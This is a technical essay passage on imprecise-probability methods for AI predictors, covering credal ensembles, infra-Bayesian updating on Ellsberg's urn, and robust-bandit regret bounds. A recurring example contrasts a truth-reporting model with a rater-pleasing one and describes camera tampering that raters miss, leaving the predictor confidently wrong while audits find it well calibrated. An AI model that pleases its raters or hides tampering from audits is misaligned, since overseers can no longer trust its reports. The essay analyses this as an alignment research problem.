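The simplest source of a set of forecasts is an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting points. The usual practice is to average their predictions. If three networks give rain probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, the same as if all three had given 0.5. Reporting the interval from the smallest to the largest, 0.2 to 0.8, preserves the disagreement. Manchingal and Cuzzolin report that ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates in several comparisons, but mention critics who say they take a lot of computation to train and have little theoretical foundation. As noted earlier, differences between training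 runs mainly reveal approximation errors, not missing evidence.

In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) deliberately vary the prior and likelihood of a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one value for each, and normally starts from one prior and one likelihood. Their method takes a short list of each and computes a posterior for every pair, so four priors and three likelihoods need twelve posteriors. Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so the method approximates them with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution. The set contains all weighted averages of the resulting posteriors. For a new input, the method turns this set into a set of predictive distributions, from which the user can take either a region of likely outputs or the single output with the highest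 lower probability.

The method also tries to separate noise, such as the randomness of a fair coin, from ignorance. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 0.5. The method uses the lowest entropy in the set to measure noise, and the gap between the lowest and the highest to measure ignorance. A precise 0.5 has a gap of 0, while the interval 0.1 to 0.9 has a gap of 0.53 bits, so the gap distinguishes two cases that would look the same if both were reported as a single 0.5. However, the gap is an erratic measure of ignorance. It is only 0.03 bits for the interval 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.72 bits for the equally wide interval 0 to 0.2, so a predictor would do better to report the interval itself.

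Caprio and colleagues report that their method measures the two types of uncertainty and tells them apart better than single Bayesian networks, ensembles of them and Bayesian model averaging. They also report better results than an ensemble at predicting the motion of vehicles for autonomous driving and at modelling glucose and insulin for an artificial pancreas. They leave comparisons with conformal prediction to future work, and advise users who care mainly about speed to choose ordinary training. Their claim that a single Bayesian network cannot capture ignorance at all is too strong, because the spread of its posterior can represent ignorance where the data bear on the question, as with the Beta distributions for a coin.

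Manchingal and Cuzzolin illustrate what such methods might offer with two pictures from ImageNet-A, a collection chosen to fool image classifiers. A standard network misclassified both, with confidences of 86.9 and 94.95 per cent. An uncertainty-aware version of the same network also misclassified both, but with confidences of 3.96 and 32.93 per cent. Two pictures are too few to test the methods. A network that was unsure about everything would do as well on them, so a test would also need to measure the network's confidence when it is right.

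A credal set can also come from several training sets. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) build one using data from several sources, such as hospitals, each with its own distribution. The set is meant to contain the distribution of the next source. They then derive upper bounds on a model's expected loss, first for a finite list of models in which one makes no errors, then without that condition, and finally for infinite classes of models. Ordinary learning theory, which assumes a single distribution, is a special case.

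This all depends on whether the set contains the next distribution, and the paper's small examples show how hard it is to get the set's size right. One example has four training sets and three possible outcomes. Across the four fitted distributions, the highest probabilities of these outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing by the largest gives upper bounds of 0.5, 1 and 0.75, and the lower bounds are all 0. The resulting set contains all four distributions, but its bounds are so wide that they provide very little information.

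In another example, the first training set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second of six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of each number is its smallest frequency in any training set where it occurs, because Caprio and colleagues do not want to give a lower probability of 0 to something they have observed. A 4 therefore gets a lower probability of 1/3. Their rule also gives "5 or 6" a lower probability of 2/3, so the upper probability of a 4 is 1 − 2/3, which is also 1/3. Every distribution in the resulting set therefore gives a 4 a probability of 1/3, although the second training set contains no 4s. Since the set of distributions excludes the frequencies observed in one of the two sources used to build it, there is little reason to trust that it includes the distribution of a third source.

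ε-contamination, which the same work also considers, adds some variety around each fitted distribution, but the builder chooses ε. In all these methods, the set spans only the variety that its builder put in or that the training data happened to contain. Where all the members share an assumption that decides the answer, they will agree, and the interval will be narrow for a reason that has nothing to do with evidence.

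Suppose a builder uses twelve different priors over a network's parameters, and all of them happen to imply a probability of 0.5 for H1. After 10,000 checkable items, the reported interval for H1 is the single point 0.5. Collecting data from more sources may not help. If a builder gathers labelled video from fifty vaults but human raters supply all the labels, all fifty distributions describe what raters believe. If someone tampers with a camera too cleverly for a rater to notice, every member of the set will give a high probability to the label "diamond present". The predictor would report a narrow interval around the wrong answer, and audits by the same raters would find it well calibrated.

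## Infradistributions and their update rule

A learner's world may be more complex than any hypothesis it can compute, in which case the true environment is not among its hypotheses and realizability fails. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such learners. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argues that an artificial general intelligence would always face this problem, because its environment is the whole world, which contains the system itself and can contain more complex systems. Realizability can also fail because the learner did not consider the true environment, a case that *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* includes.

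Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world, and under their update rule a cautious agent keeps to its plans. The rule suits agents, but its results are hard to use as reports of evidence because they depend on what the agent stands to gain.

### Partial hypotheses

Suppose every second bit of a long sequence is 0, and the other bits come from a process too complex for the learner to model. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits, so the learner can consider the simple pattern only together with some guess about the other bits. Under hypothesis A, every second bit is 0 and each of the other bits is 1 with probability 0.01. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin toss. If half of the first 100 other bits are 1s, the first 200 bits favour B with a likelihood ratio of about 10⁴⁰. The learner then gives the next 0 in the pattern a probability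 of about 0.5, although the pattern has held all 100 times. A would have fit the data better than B with a better guess about the other bits, such as a fair coin, but a learner can't rely on having a good guess about a process it cannot model.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the bits the learner knows how to predict and leave the others unspecified. In Diffractor's example, the hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is certain to be 0. It is true if the distribution that generates the sequence belongs to this credal set, however complicated the rest of the sequence is. Within the set, the probability of a 1 is 0 at every second place and can be anything from 0 to 1 elsewhere.

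For a learner that acts, a hypothesis is a set of environments. An environment gives the probability of each observation, given the actions and observations so far. The learner chooses by maximin, taking the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set. On AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes this as imagining an adversary who selects a distribution from the set. Diffractor calls the adversary "Murphy". The learner need not believe that the world is hostile. If the true environment belongs to the set, the learner's expected payoff is at least the worst-case value, and it may be much higher. Kosoy adds that regret bounds, which limit how much a learner loses by not knowing its environment, carry over to the theory.

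Credal sets are enough for a large part of the theory. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the older sequence now recommends as an introduction, goes beyond them only in the last of its five parts. Updating requires something more general than credal sets.

### How an update can break a plan

In this version of Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 without betting.

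Let β be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. Before the announcement, a plan to bet on black has an expected value of β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 under every distribution in the credal set. A plan to bet on red has an expected value of 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is lowest, at 1/3, when there are no yellow balls. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

After the announcement "not yellow", member-by-member updating gives red a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + β), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and black a probability that ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for betting on red and 0 for betting on black, so the agent switches to red. An agent that always switches this way has in effect adopted the plan to bet on red, which lowers its guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3.

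In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (2009), Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort distinguish two principles that conflict here. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. Consequentialism requires its choices after an observation to depend only on payoffs that are still possible. An agent that satisfies both must maximise expected utility with a single prior and update by Bayes' rule, so anyone with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up at least one.

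Most people who prefer bets with known odds give up dynamic consistency. Dominiak and colleagues tested 90 people on a version of the urn and analysed the answers of 84. Of the 46 who preferred known odds, 35 satisfied consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, 6 did the reverse and 5 satisfied neither. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues also found that most people who avoid unknown odds satisfy consequentialism. These experiments don't settle how an artificial agent should choose. Kosoy and Appel keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism.

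### Measures with an offset

Updating each member separately discards the announcement's probability under that member and the payoff from yellow, both of which the original plan relied on. "Not yellow" has a probability of 1/3 if there are no black balls and 1 if there are 60, but the rule rescales both members to a total probability of 1. The payoff from yellow contributed 2/3 to the expected value under the first member and nothing under the second.

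Infra-Bayesianism keeps both by replacing each probability distribution with an a-measure, short for affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define it for finite problems as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant offset. If f is a payoff scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its value under the a-measure is

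λE[f] + b

where E[f] is the expected value of f under μ. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs, and the value of a payoff is the smallest value that any pair gives it. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

The full definition also requires that values change continuously with the payoff, and that a constant payoff of 0 has value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has value 1. The set must also include every pair that could be added without lowering any minimum, so two sets that give every payoff the same value count as the same infradistribution. Some of the pairs this adds contain negative probabilities, but these pairs never determine a value.

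To update, let L be 1 on the outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoff that the agent would have received on those other outcomes. Each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The term λμL is the part of the measure that fits the observation, without rescaling. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected payoff from the outcomes that the observation has ruled out, and the update adds it to the offset. In the urn, the two corners of the credal set become:

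| Black balls | Measure on red | Measure on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The smallest value is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, the same as before the announcement, so the agent carries out its plan. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear and creates no new corners, so checking the corners is enough.

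The last step is normalisation. One subtracts the smallest offset from every value and rescales, so that

new value of f = (raw value of f − raw value of 0) / (raw value of 1 − raw value of 0).

Here the raw values of 0 and 1 are already 0 and 1, so normalisation changes nothing. If the two raw values were equal, normalisation would mean dividing by zero. This happens when nothing the agent does can affect its worst case. For instance, if the credal set allowed an urn with only yellow balls and yellow paid 0, the worst case would be 0 for every bet.

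For a single distribution μ, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The raw value of f is μ(Lf) + μ((1 − L)g), and the raw value of 0 is μ((1 − L)g). Subtracting the second from the first removes the g term, and dividing by μ(L) gives μ(Lf) / μ(L), the ordinary conditional expectation. With 30 balls of each colour, the value of betting on red after "not yellow" is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2 if yellow pays 1, and (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 if it pays 0. With several members, the offsets μ((1 − L)g) differ, but the rule subtracts the same amount from all of them, so g no longer cancels.

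The offset can also depend on what the agent would have done. In an example from Diffractor, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". If the coin lands heads and there are no offsets, both answers have a worst case of 0. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, so "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5. If it would have said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, so "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0. The better answer changes between these two cases, so the agent needs to know its policy after tails to choose well after heads.

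### Where the rule comes from

Kosoy credits the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), which works with preferences between acts and does not use a-measures. She regards the combination with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from rewards, as the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains the idea that Gilboa and Schmeidler used for updating. To compare two acts after an event E, the agent replaces both acts' payoffs outside E with the same fixed amount h, then uses its earlier preference between the modified acts. With maximin, each h gives a different update rule, whereas with a single prior the choice of h makes no difference.

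Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize. In their view this suits a pessimistic agent, who treats the event that occurred as a disappointment. The rule then amounts to keeping only the members that gave E the highest probability and applying Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, only the member with no yellow balls remains, so red has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3. If yellow pays 1, the agent keeps its original plan. If yellow pays 0, the agent switches to black, although the original plan was to bet on red, which guaranteed 1/3 while black guaranteed nothing.

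*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) therefore includes this version among the rules that reverse at least one of Ellsberg's choices. This criticism is compatible with Kosoy's credit, because the rule preserves the plan if h is the actual payoff on the branches that did not happen, which is g in the infra-Bayesian formula.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep plans another way, by applying Bayes' rule to only some members of the set, chosen according to the choice the agent faces. The result is still a set of ordinary probability distributions. In their example, one colour has a known probability of 1/3, a second has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, and yellow makes up the rest. Updating every member on "not yellow" gives the first colour a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. To keep the agent's plan, the first colour's updated probability must be at least 1/2 if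 yellow pays 0 and at most 1/2 if yellow pays 1.

A probability of exactly 1/2 would satisfy both requirements, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that this does not solve the problem. They add a third option, which pays the same as the other bets if the ball is yellow and 19/36 otherwise. The best plans do not change, but keeping them now requires a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow pays 0 and at most 17/36 if yellow pays 1. No updated set satisfies both conditions. The dependence on payoffs thus comes from combining maximin with dynamic consistency, and writing down the beliefs differently would not remove it.

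### One observation, several updated beliefs

In the original urn, suppose yellow pays an amount g between 0 and 1. After "not yellow", the infra-Bayesian rule gives a bet on red a normalised value of 1 / (1 + 2g) and a bet on black a value of 2g / (1 + 2g):

| Payoff if yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Red |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Red |
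| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Black |

Every row has the same urn, credal set and announcement. Someone who read these values as probabilities would conclude that the ball is certainly red in the top row and probably black in the bottom one.

In those two rows, every payoff has the value it would have under a single distribution. If yellow pays 1, the member with no black balls never gives a lower value than the member with 60, because its offset of 2/3 is at least as much as any bet on black could add. Removing it therefore doesn't change the minimum or the infradistribution. This does no harm to a maximin agent. But someone who prefers another decision rule, such as a Hurwicz mixture, or who wants to know how much the evidence leaves open, can't recover from the updated state the possibility that there are no black balls.

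The values in the middle rows do not behave like lower probabilities. Unlike Walley's lower expectations, which always scale with the payoff, they can stay the same when the payoff rises. With g = 0.25, a contract that pays 0.25 on black and one that pays 1 on black both have a value of 0.33. Raising the payoff above 0.25 does not increase the value because the worst case is then an urn without black balls.

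A learner can also spread an ordinary prior over several infradistributions. It then updates each one and multiplies its weight by the raw value of 1 minus the raw value of 0, which replaces the probability of the evidence. Suppose one hypothesis leaves the proportion of black balls open, as above, another fixes the urn at 30 balls of each colour, and both start with a weight of 1/2. If yellow pays 1, the multipliers after "not yellow" are 1 and 2/3, so the open hypothesis rises to 0.6. If yellow pays 0, they are 1/3 and 2/3, and it falls to 0.33. The weights therefore don't simply measure evidence either, since the effect of the same announcement depends on what yellow pays.

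The rater example is more favourable. The starting set is vacuous over H1 (truth-reporting) and H2 (rater-pleasing), and the model repeats the raters' mistake on three audited items. L is now the probability of this record under each hypothesis. If the payoff on every other record would have been 1, the updated interval for H1 is 0 to 0.00015, the same as under Alpha Cut. If it would have been 0, the interval is still 0 to 1. After 10,000 checkable items, the interval is 0 to 1 with either payoff.

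So with g = 1, the rule shares Alpha Cut's advantage over member-by-member updating. Setting g to 1 by convention, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's favoured rule does, also lets a predictor update without knowing anyone's payoffs. But in the urn, this convention gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 after a single draw. It treats the urn as if it had no yellow balls, only because that composition makes "not yellow" most probable. Alpha Cut has a similar fault when it excludes a fair coin after one toss.

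### What a predictor could report instead

A predictor that chooses no actions has no payoff of its own to use as g. Its developers could supply one, but its answers would then depend on that payoff. This conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty, under which answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data. Taking g from each user would avoid imposing the developers' payoffs, but two users with different stakes would then receive different accounts of the same evidence and could not check them against each other.

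The most complete alternative is to report the original credal set together with the observation. For the urn, one would report that 30 of the 90 balls are red, between 0 and 60 are black, the rest are yellow, and the ball drawn is not yellow. Each user can then insert their own payoffs and carry out the infra-Bayesian update. But the report would be very large for a predictor trained on a large dataset, because it would have to describe what each member of the predictor's set implies about every dataset it might have seen instead.

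A shorter report is enough if the user would have received the same payoff on every branch that the observation ruled out. It lists, for each corner of the set, the updated probabilities and the probability that the corner gave the observation:

| Corner | Updated probability of red | Probability of "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1 | 1/3 |
| 60 black balls | 1/3 | 1 |

A user who would have received g from yellow can calculate each offset by multiplying g by the probability of yellow. With no black balls and g = 1, the offset is 2/3, as calculated earlier. The last column is also useful to people with no plan to protect, because it shows which members predicted the observation badly. In the rater example, it would show something that can't be seen from the interval from 0 to 1, that the members most confident in H1 gave the audited record a very low probability.

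The simplest report is the member-by-member interval, which here is 1/3 to 1 for red. It depends on the set and the observation, not on anyone's payoffs. Pires shows that it also has a clear meaning for decisions. In her axioms, preferences after an event E ignore payoffs outside E. In addition, if an act is worth a constant amount y after E, then the same act, changed to pay y outside E, must have been worth y beforehand. Provided that every member gives E a positive probability, only member-by-member updating satisfies these axioms. For example, a bet that pays 1 on red and 0 otherwise is worth 1/3 after "not yellow". If the bet is changed to pay 1/3 on yellow, its lower expectation before the draw is also 1/3. The lower end of the interval is therefore the most a maximin agent would pay before the draw for a bet on red that is refunded on yellow.

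*Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes another rule under which the updated value of a payoff depends only on its values on the observed event. Under this rule, agents may care when they receive information, even if it does not change what they finally get.

A maximin user who acts on the simple interval may abandon a good plan, as the agent with the urn did. The user can avoid this by planning with the original set before the observation and then following the plan. Someone who receives 1 if the ball is yellow would choose black in advance and would not need the updated interval for that decision. But this works only for observations the user anticipated, and many people consult a predictor after they have seen the evidence. They would have to work out what they would have planned, which requires the original set, or at least the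 probability of the evidence under each corner.

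## What infra-Bayesian learners can guarantee

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves part of the world unspecified, so a learner that relies on it cannot expect to match someone who knows the whole truth. It can aim to match someone who knows the true hypothesis and prepares for the worst case that hypothesis allows. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, formulates this aim as a repeated game, which Kosoy and her co-authors now call the robust bandit. They have since proved how quickly a learner can approach this level of performance and when the computation is feasible.

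### The robust bandit game

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a reward each time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the robust version as a game of T rounds between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the true hypothesis. In each round:

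1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
3. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward that depends, in a way it knows, on the arm and the outcome.

Like "Murphy" in the previous section, the adversary stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified. It can choose differently every round and react to everything that has happened so far.

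Each arm's worst case is the lower expectation of its reward under the true hypothesis. Let V* be the best of these worst cases. Then

regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, each of two arms gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 can change every round by an unknown mechanism, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. V* is therefore 0.4, and a learner that always plays arm 2 never has positive regret.

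Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent, which plays arm 2, with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. A Bayesian agent that is sure the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 plays arm 1. If the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, it earns on average 0.5 less per round than it would have from arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent earns on average at most 0.3 less per round than it would have from the better arm. But as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also choose arm 2, because its average chance is 0.6 and that of arm 1 is 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but not that every single prior would.

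### Why not compete with hindsight?

The usual benchmark against an adversary is the single arm that would have given the most reward in hindsight. Suppose arm 1 would have given a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 in every round, and arm 2 with probability 0.4. A learner that always played arm 2 has an expected regret of 0.3 per round by the hindsight standard and none by the robust one.

The best arm in hindsight earns at least V* per round, because the arm that guarantees V* would have earned at least that much whatever the adversary did. A learner with low hindsight regret therefore also has low robust regret, but the converse does not always hold.

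Kosoy accepts this "weaker notion of regret" because it lets her assume less about the world. Methods that compete with the best of infinitely many arms in hindsight typically assume that the reward varies with the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy requires only that the credal set varies with the arm in a regular way. In her example, a city chooses its traffic light settings every day. A small change to the lights might make many drivers switch routes, so the result of one setting may reveal little about what a similar one would have achieved.

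Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of multi-step problems in which hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps. This lower bound does not apply to robust regret.

### Securing the value without finding the truth

The robust benchmark may let a learner settle for 0.4 per round in a world that offers more, depending on which hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose it considers both the hypothesis from the two-arm example, A, and a hypothesis B, under which arm 1's probability of reward is always at least 0.6 and arm 2 is as before. V* is 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B.

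A simple learner could start with arm 1 and switch permanently to arm 2 if its total reward falls further below 0.6 per round than chance could plausibly explain. If arm 1 keeps giving a reward with probability 0.65, the learner stays with it and earns more than either hypothesis guarantees. It never learns whether the adversary picked A or B, because both allow a probability of 0.65. If the adversary instead lowers that probability to 0.3, the learner soon rejects B and moves to arm 2. By then it has earned close to 0.6 per round, so it has lost nothing compared with what A guarantees.

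Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true of the same environment. If a learner has low regret against every hypothesis in its class, its average reward is at least about what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The agent in the experiment had only hypothesis A, so it would have stayed with arm 2 however high arm 1's rewards were. Aryal and colleagues defend this as the right response to a mechanism that might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But the learner that also considers B can exploit arm 1 while its rewards are high and leave when they fall, losing little reward in the process.

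### How fast regret grows

Kosoy's thesis proves that, for a large class of linear hypotheses, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds from growing faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, up to the same factors. Ignoring those factors and taking the constant to be 1, the average would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

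A linear hypothesis fixes some equations that the expected outcome must satisfy and leaves the rest open. In a simplified version of the traffic example, the residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses the same third road at its own intersection. The expected total of their trips and the expected traffic on the third road are constants that the learner doesn't know. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and can change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Giving both intersections the same timings is one way to get the best worst-case result, because the total waiting time then doesn't depend on where the residents go.

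Kosoy notes that the regret bounds are often poor if each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward, as B was for arm 1. With only a few arms, as in that example, ordinary methods for adversarial bandits already work. The guarantee also usually requires the learner to see more than its reward, such as the number of trips on each road in the traffic example.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general classes of hypotheses and improve the bound for the linear class, so that regret grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters instead of its square. They also cover decision problems with several steps. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, they prove a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT) after T episodes, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms and put both bounds on the same reward scale, the new bound is smaller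 only once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with ten states and four actions. Appel and Kosoy do not address how to run their algorithms efficiently.

### An ellipsoid that grows with each surprise

Kosoy and Pathak supply an efficient learner for a narrower linear class. They begin with a simpler algorithm whose regret is of order T^(2/3).

The algorithm combines the arm and the expected outcome into one vector, (1, arm, outcome). The equations of the true hypothesis confine this vector to a flat subspace, which the learner does not know. The learner represents the part of the subspace it has seen so far by an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball. It then works in blocks of n rounds:

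1. For each arm, it takes the outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid when combined with that arm. These are its guesses about what the adversary can do.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, it picks that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the arm whose worst guessed outcome gives the highest reward.
3. It plays the arm n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. If not, it changes nothing.

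Suppose the true hypothesis fixes only the sum of two quantities, like the trips to the beach and the cinema, and they have been equal so far. The ellipsoid then contains few other splits, so the learner judges each arm almost as if an equal split were the only possibility. This makes the learner optimistic, because the worst case in a small set is never worse than the worst case in a larger set that includes it. If the split changes, the average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner extends the ellipsoid in that direction.

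Each surprise multiplies the volume of the ellipsoid by more than √2, and the observations limit how large the ellipsoid can become, so the number of surprises grows only as the logarithm of n. Even if the learner loses as much as possible in every block with a surprise, its total loss in those blocks is about n.

In a block without a surprise, the average outcome was among the learner's guesses for that arm, so the average reward was at least the guessed worst case. The ellipsoid strays from the true subspace only by about the noise in an average of n observations, which is of order 1/√n. The guessed worst case of the chosen arm is therefore at least V* minus about 1/√n, and over T rounds the loss is about T/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

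n + T/√n

and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal. For a million rounds, the blocks have 10,000 rounds each and both terms are 10,000, so the learner loses about 0.02 per round.

The better algorithm reduces the order to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. It replaces the sharp edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that increases with distance, and it ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far, so a block may last only a few rounds. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement. No learner can do better than order √T in this class, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known.

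### Where the computation becomes infeasible

The computationally difficult step is finding the arm with the best worst case among infinitely many. In Kosoy and Pathak's class, the arms form one ball, the outcomes form another, and the reward is linear in both. Kosoy and Pathak show that the search reduces to a problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. A known algorithm solves such problems to any required precision in polynomial time.

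Small changes to the class make learning NP-hard, which is widely believed to rule out an efficient algorithm. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions), if the arms form a polytope such as a cube, or if the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

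The simplex is the most worrying case for a predictor, because the possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes always form a simplex. Kosoy's thesis represents such outcomes this way. The efficient algorithm therefore doesn't cover the common case where the outcome is one of many categories. Some of these problems may still be manageable, since NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as problems grow.

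### An agent that faces traps

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem and on a bandit in which the better arm may be a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but assigns no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do assign a probability to that, and the greedy versions in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

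| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. With those values, each pull of the trapped arm lowers expected reward by 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it 63 or 64 times.

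The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but it had no advantage over one with the right prior. The prior didn't have to be accurate. Once a Bayesian knows which arm pays more often, it expects 0.7 − 10α from that arm, where α is the probability it gives to a risky world, so it prefers the other arm, which pays 0.3 on average, whenever α is above 0.04. The experiment also doesn't test a failure of realizability, because the Bayesian's hypotheses included risky worlds.

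In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, and they acknowledge that their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds. The same behaviour is optimal by Kosoy's standard, which compares the agent with V*, the highest value it can guarantee in the worst case. If a world could be safe or risky, the arm that is better in safe worlds has a worst case of −9.3 and the other arm has 0.3, so V* is 0.3 and the agent achieves it.

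Adding "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis would change this, because V* under that hypothesis is 0.7. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T would then have to play the better arm most of the time in safe worlds. A risky world looks the same until the first catastrophe, so the learner would eventually trigger one. Regret bounds allow this because they limit the total loss over many rounds and increase with the range of possible rewards. A guarantee of slowly growing regret would not have made the agent avoid the trap; it did so because its designers gave it a hypothesis that left the risk open.

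### What this offers a forecaster

A learner can have low regret without producing a forecast. In the rater example, checkable items cannot distinguish H1 (truth-reporting) from H2 (rater-pleasing). A learner whose reward depends only on such items can reach V* without ever estimating how likely H1 is.

The ellipsoid would also mislead readers about what is possible. It contains roughly what the adversary has done so far, so if nobody has yet tampered with the cameras, it may exclude the outcomes that tampering would produce. This is acceptable for a learner that can tolerate a few surprises, but a reader would think the excluded outcomes were known to be impossible.

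One could instead treat forecasts as the arms and the negative of the Brier penalty as the reward. A learner with low regret would then do about as well on average as a maximin forecaster who knows the true hypothesis. But like that forecaster, it would report single numbers, so its users would not see the interval.

Appel and Kosoy's learner contains a component that is closer to a forecaster. It works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever that forecast lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true hypothesis kept disagreeing with the market, its bettor would eventually own more than all the wealth, which is impossible. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the market's total error relative to any true hypothesis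 is therefore at most

ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ)

where the error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between distributions, from the forecast to the nearest member of the credal set.

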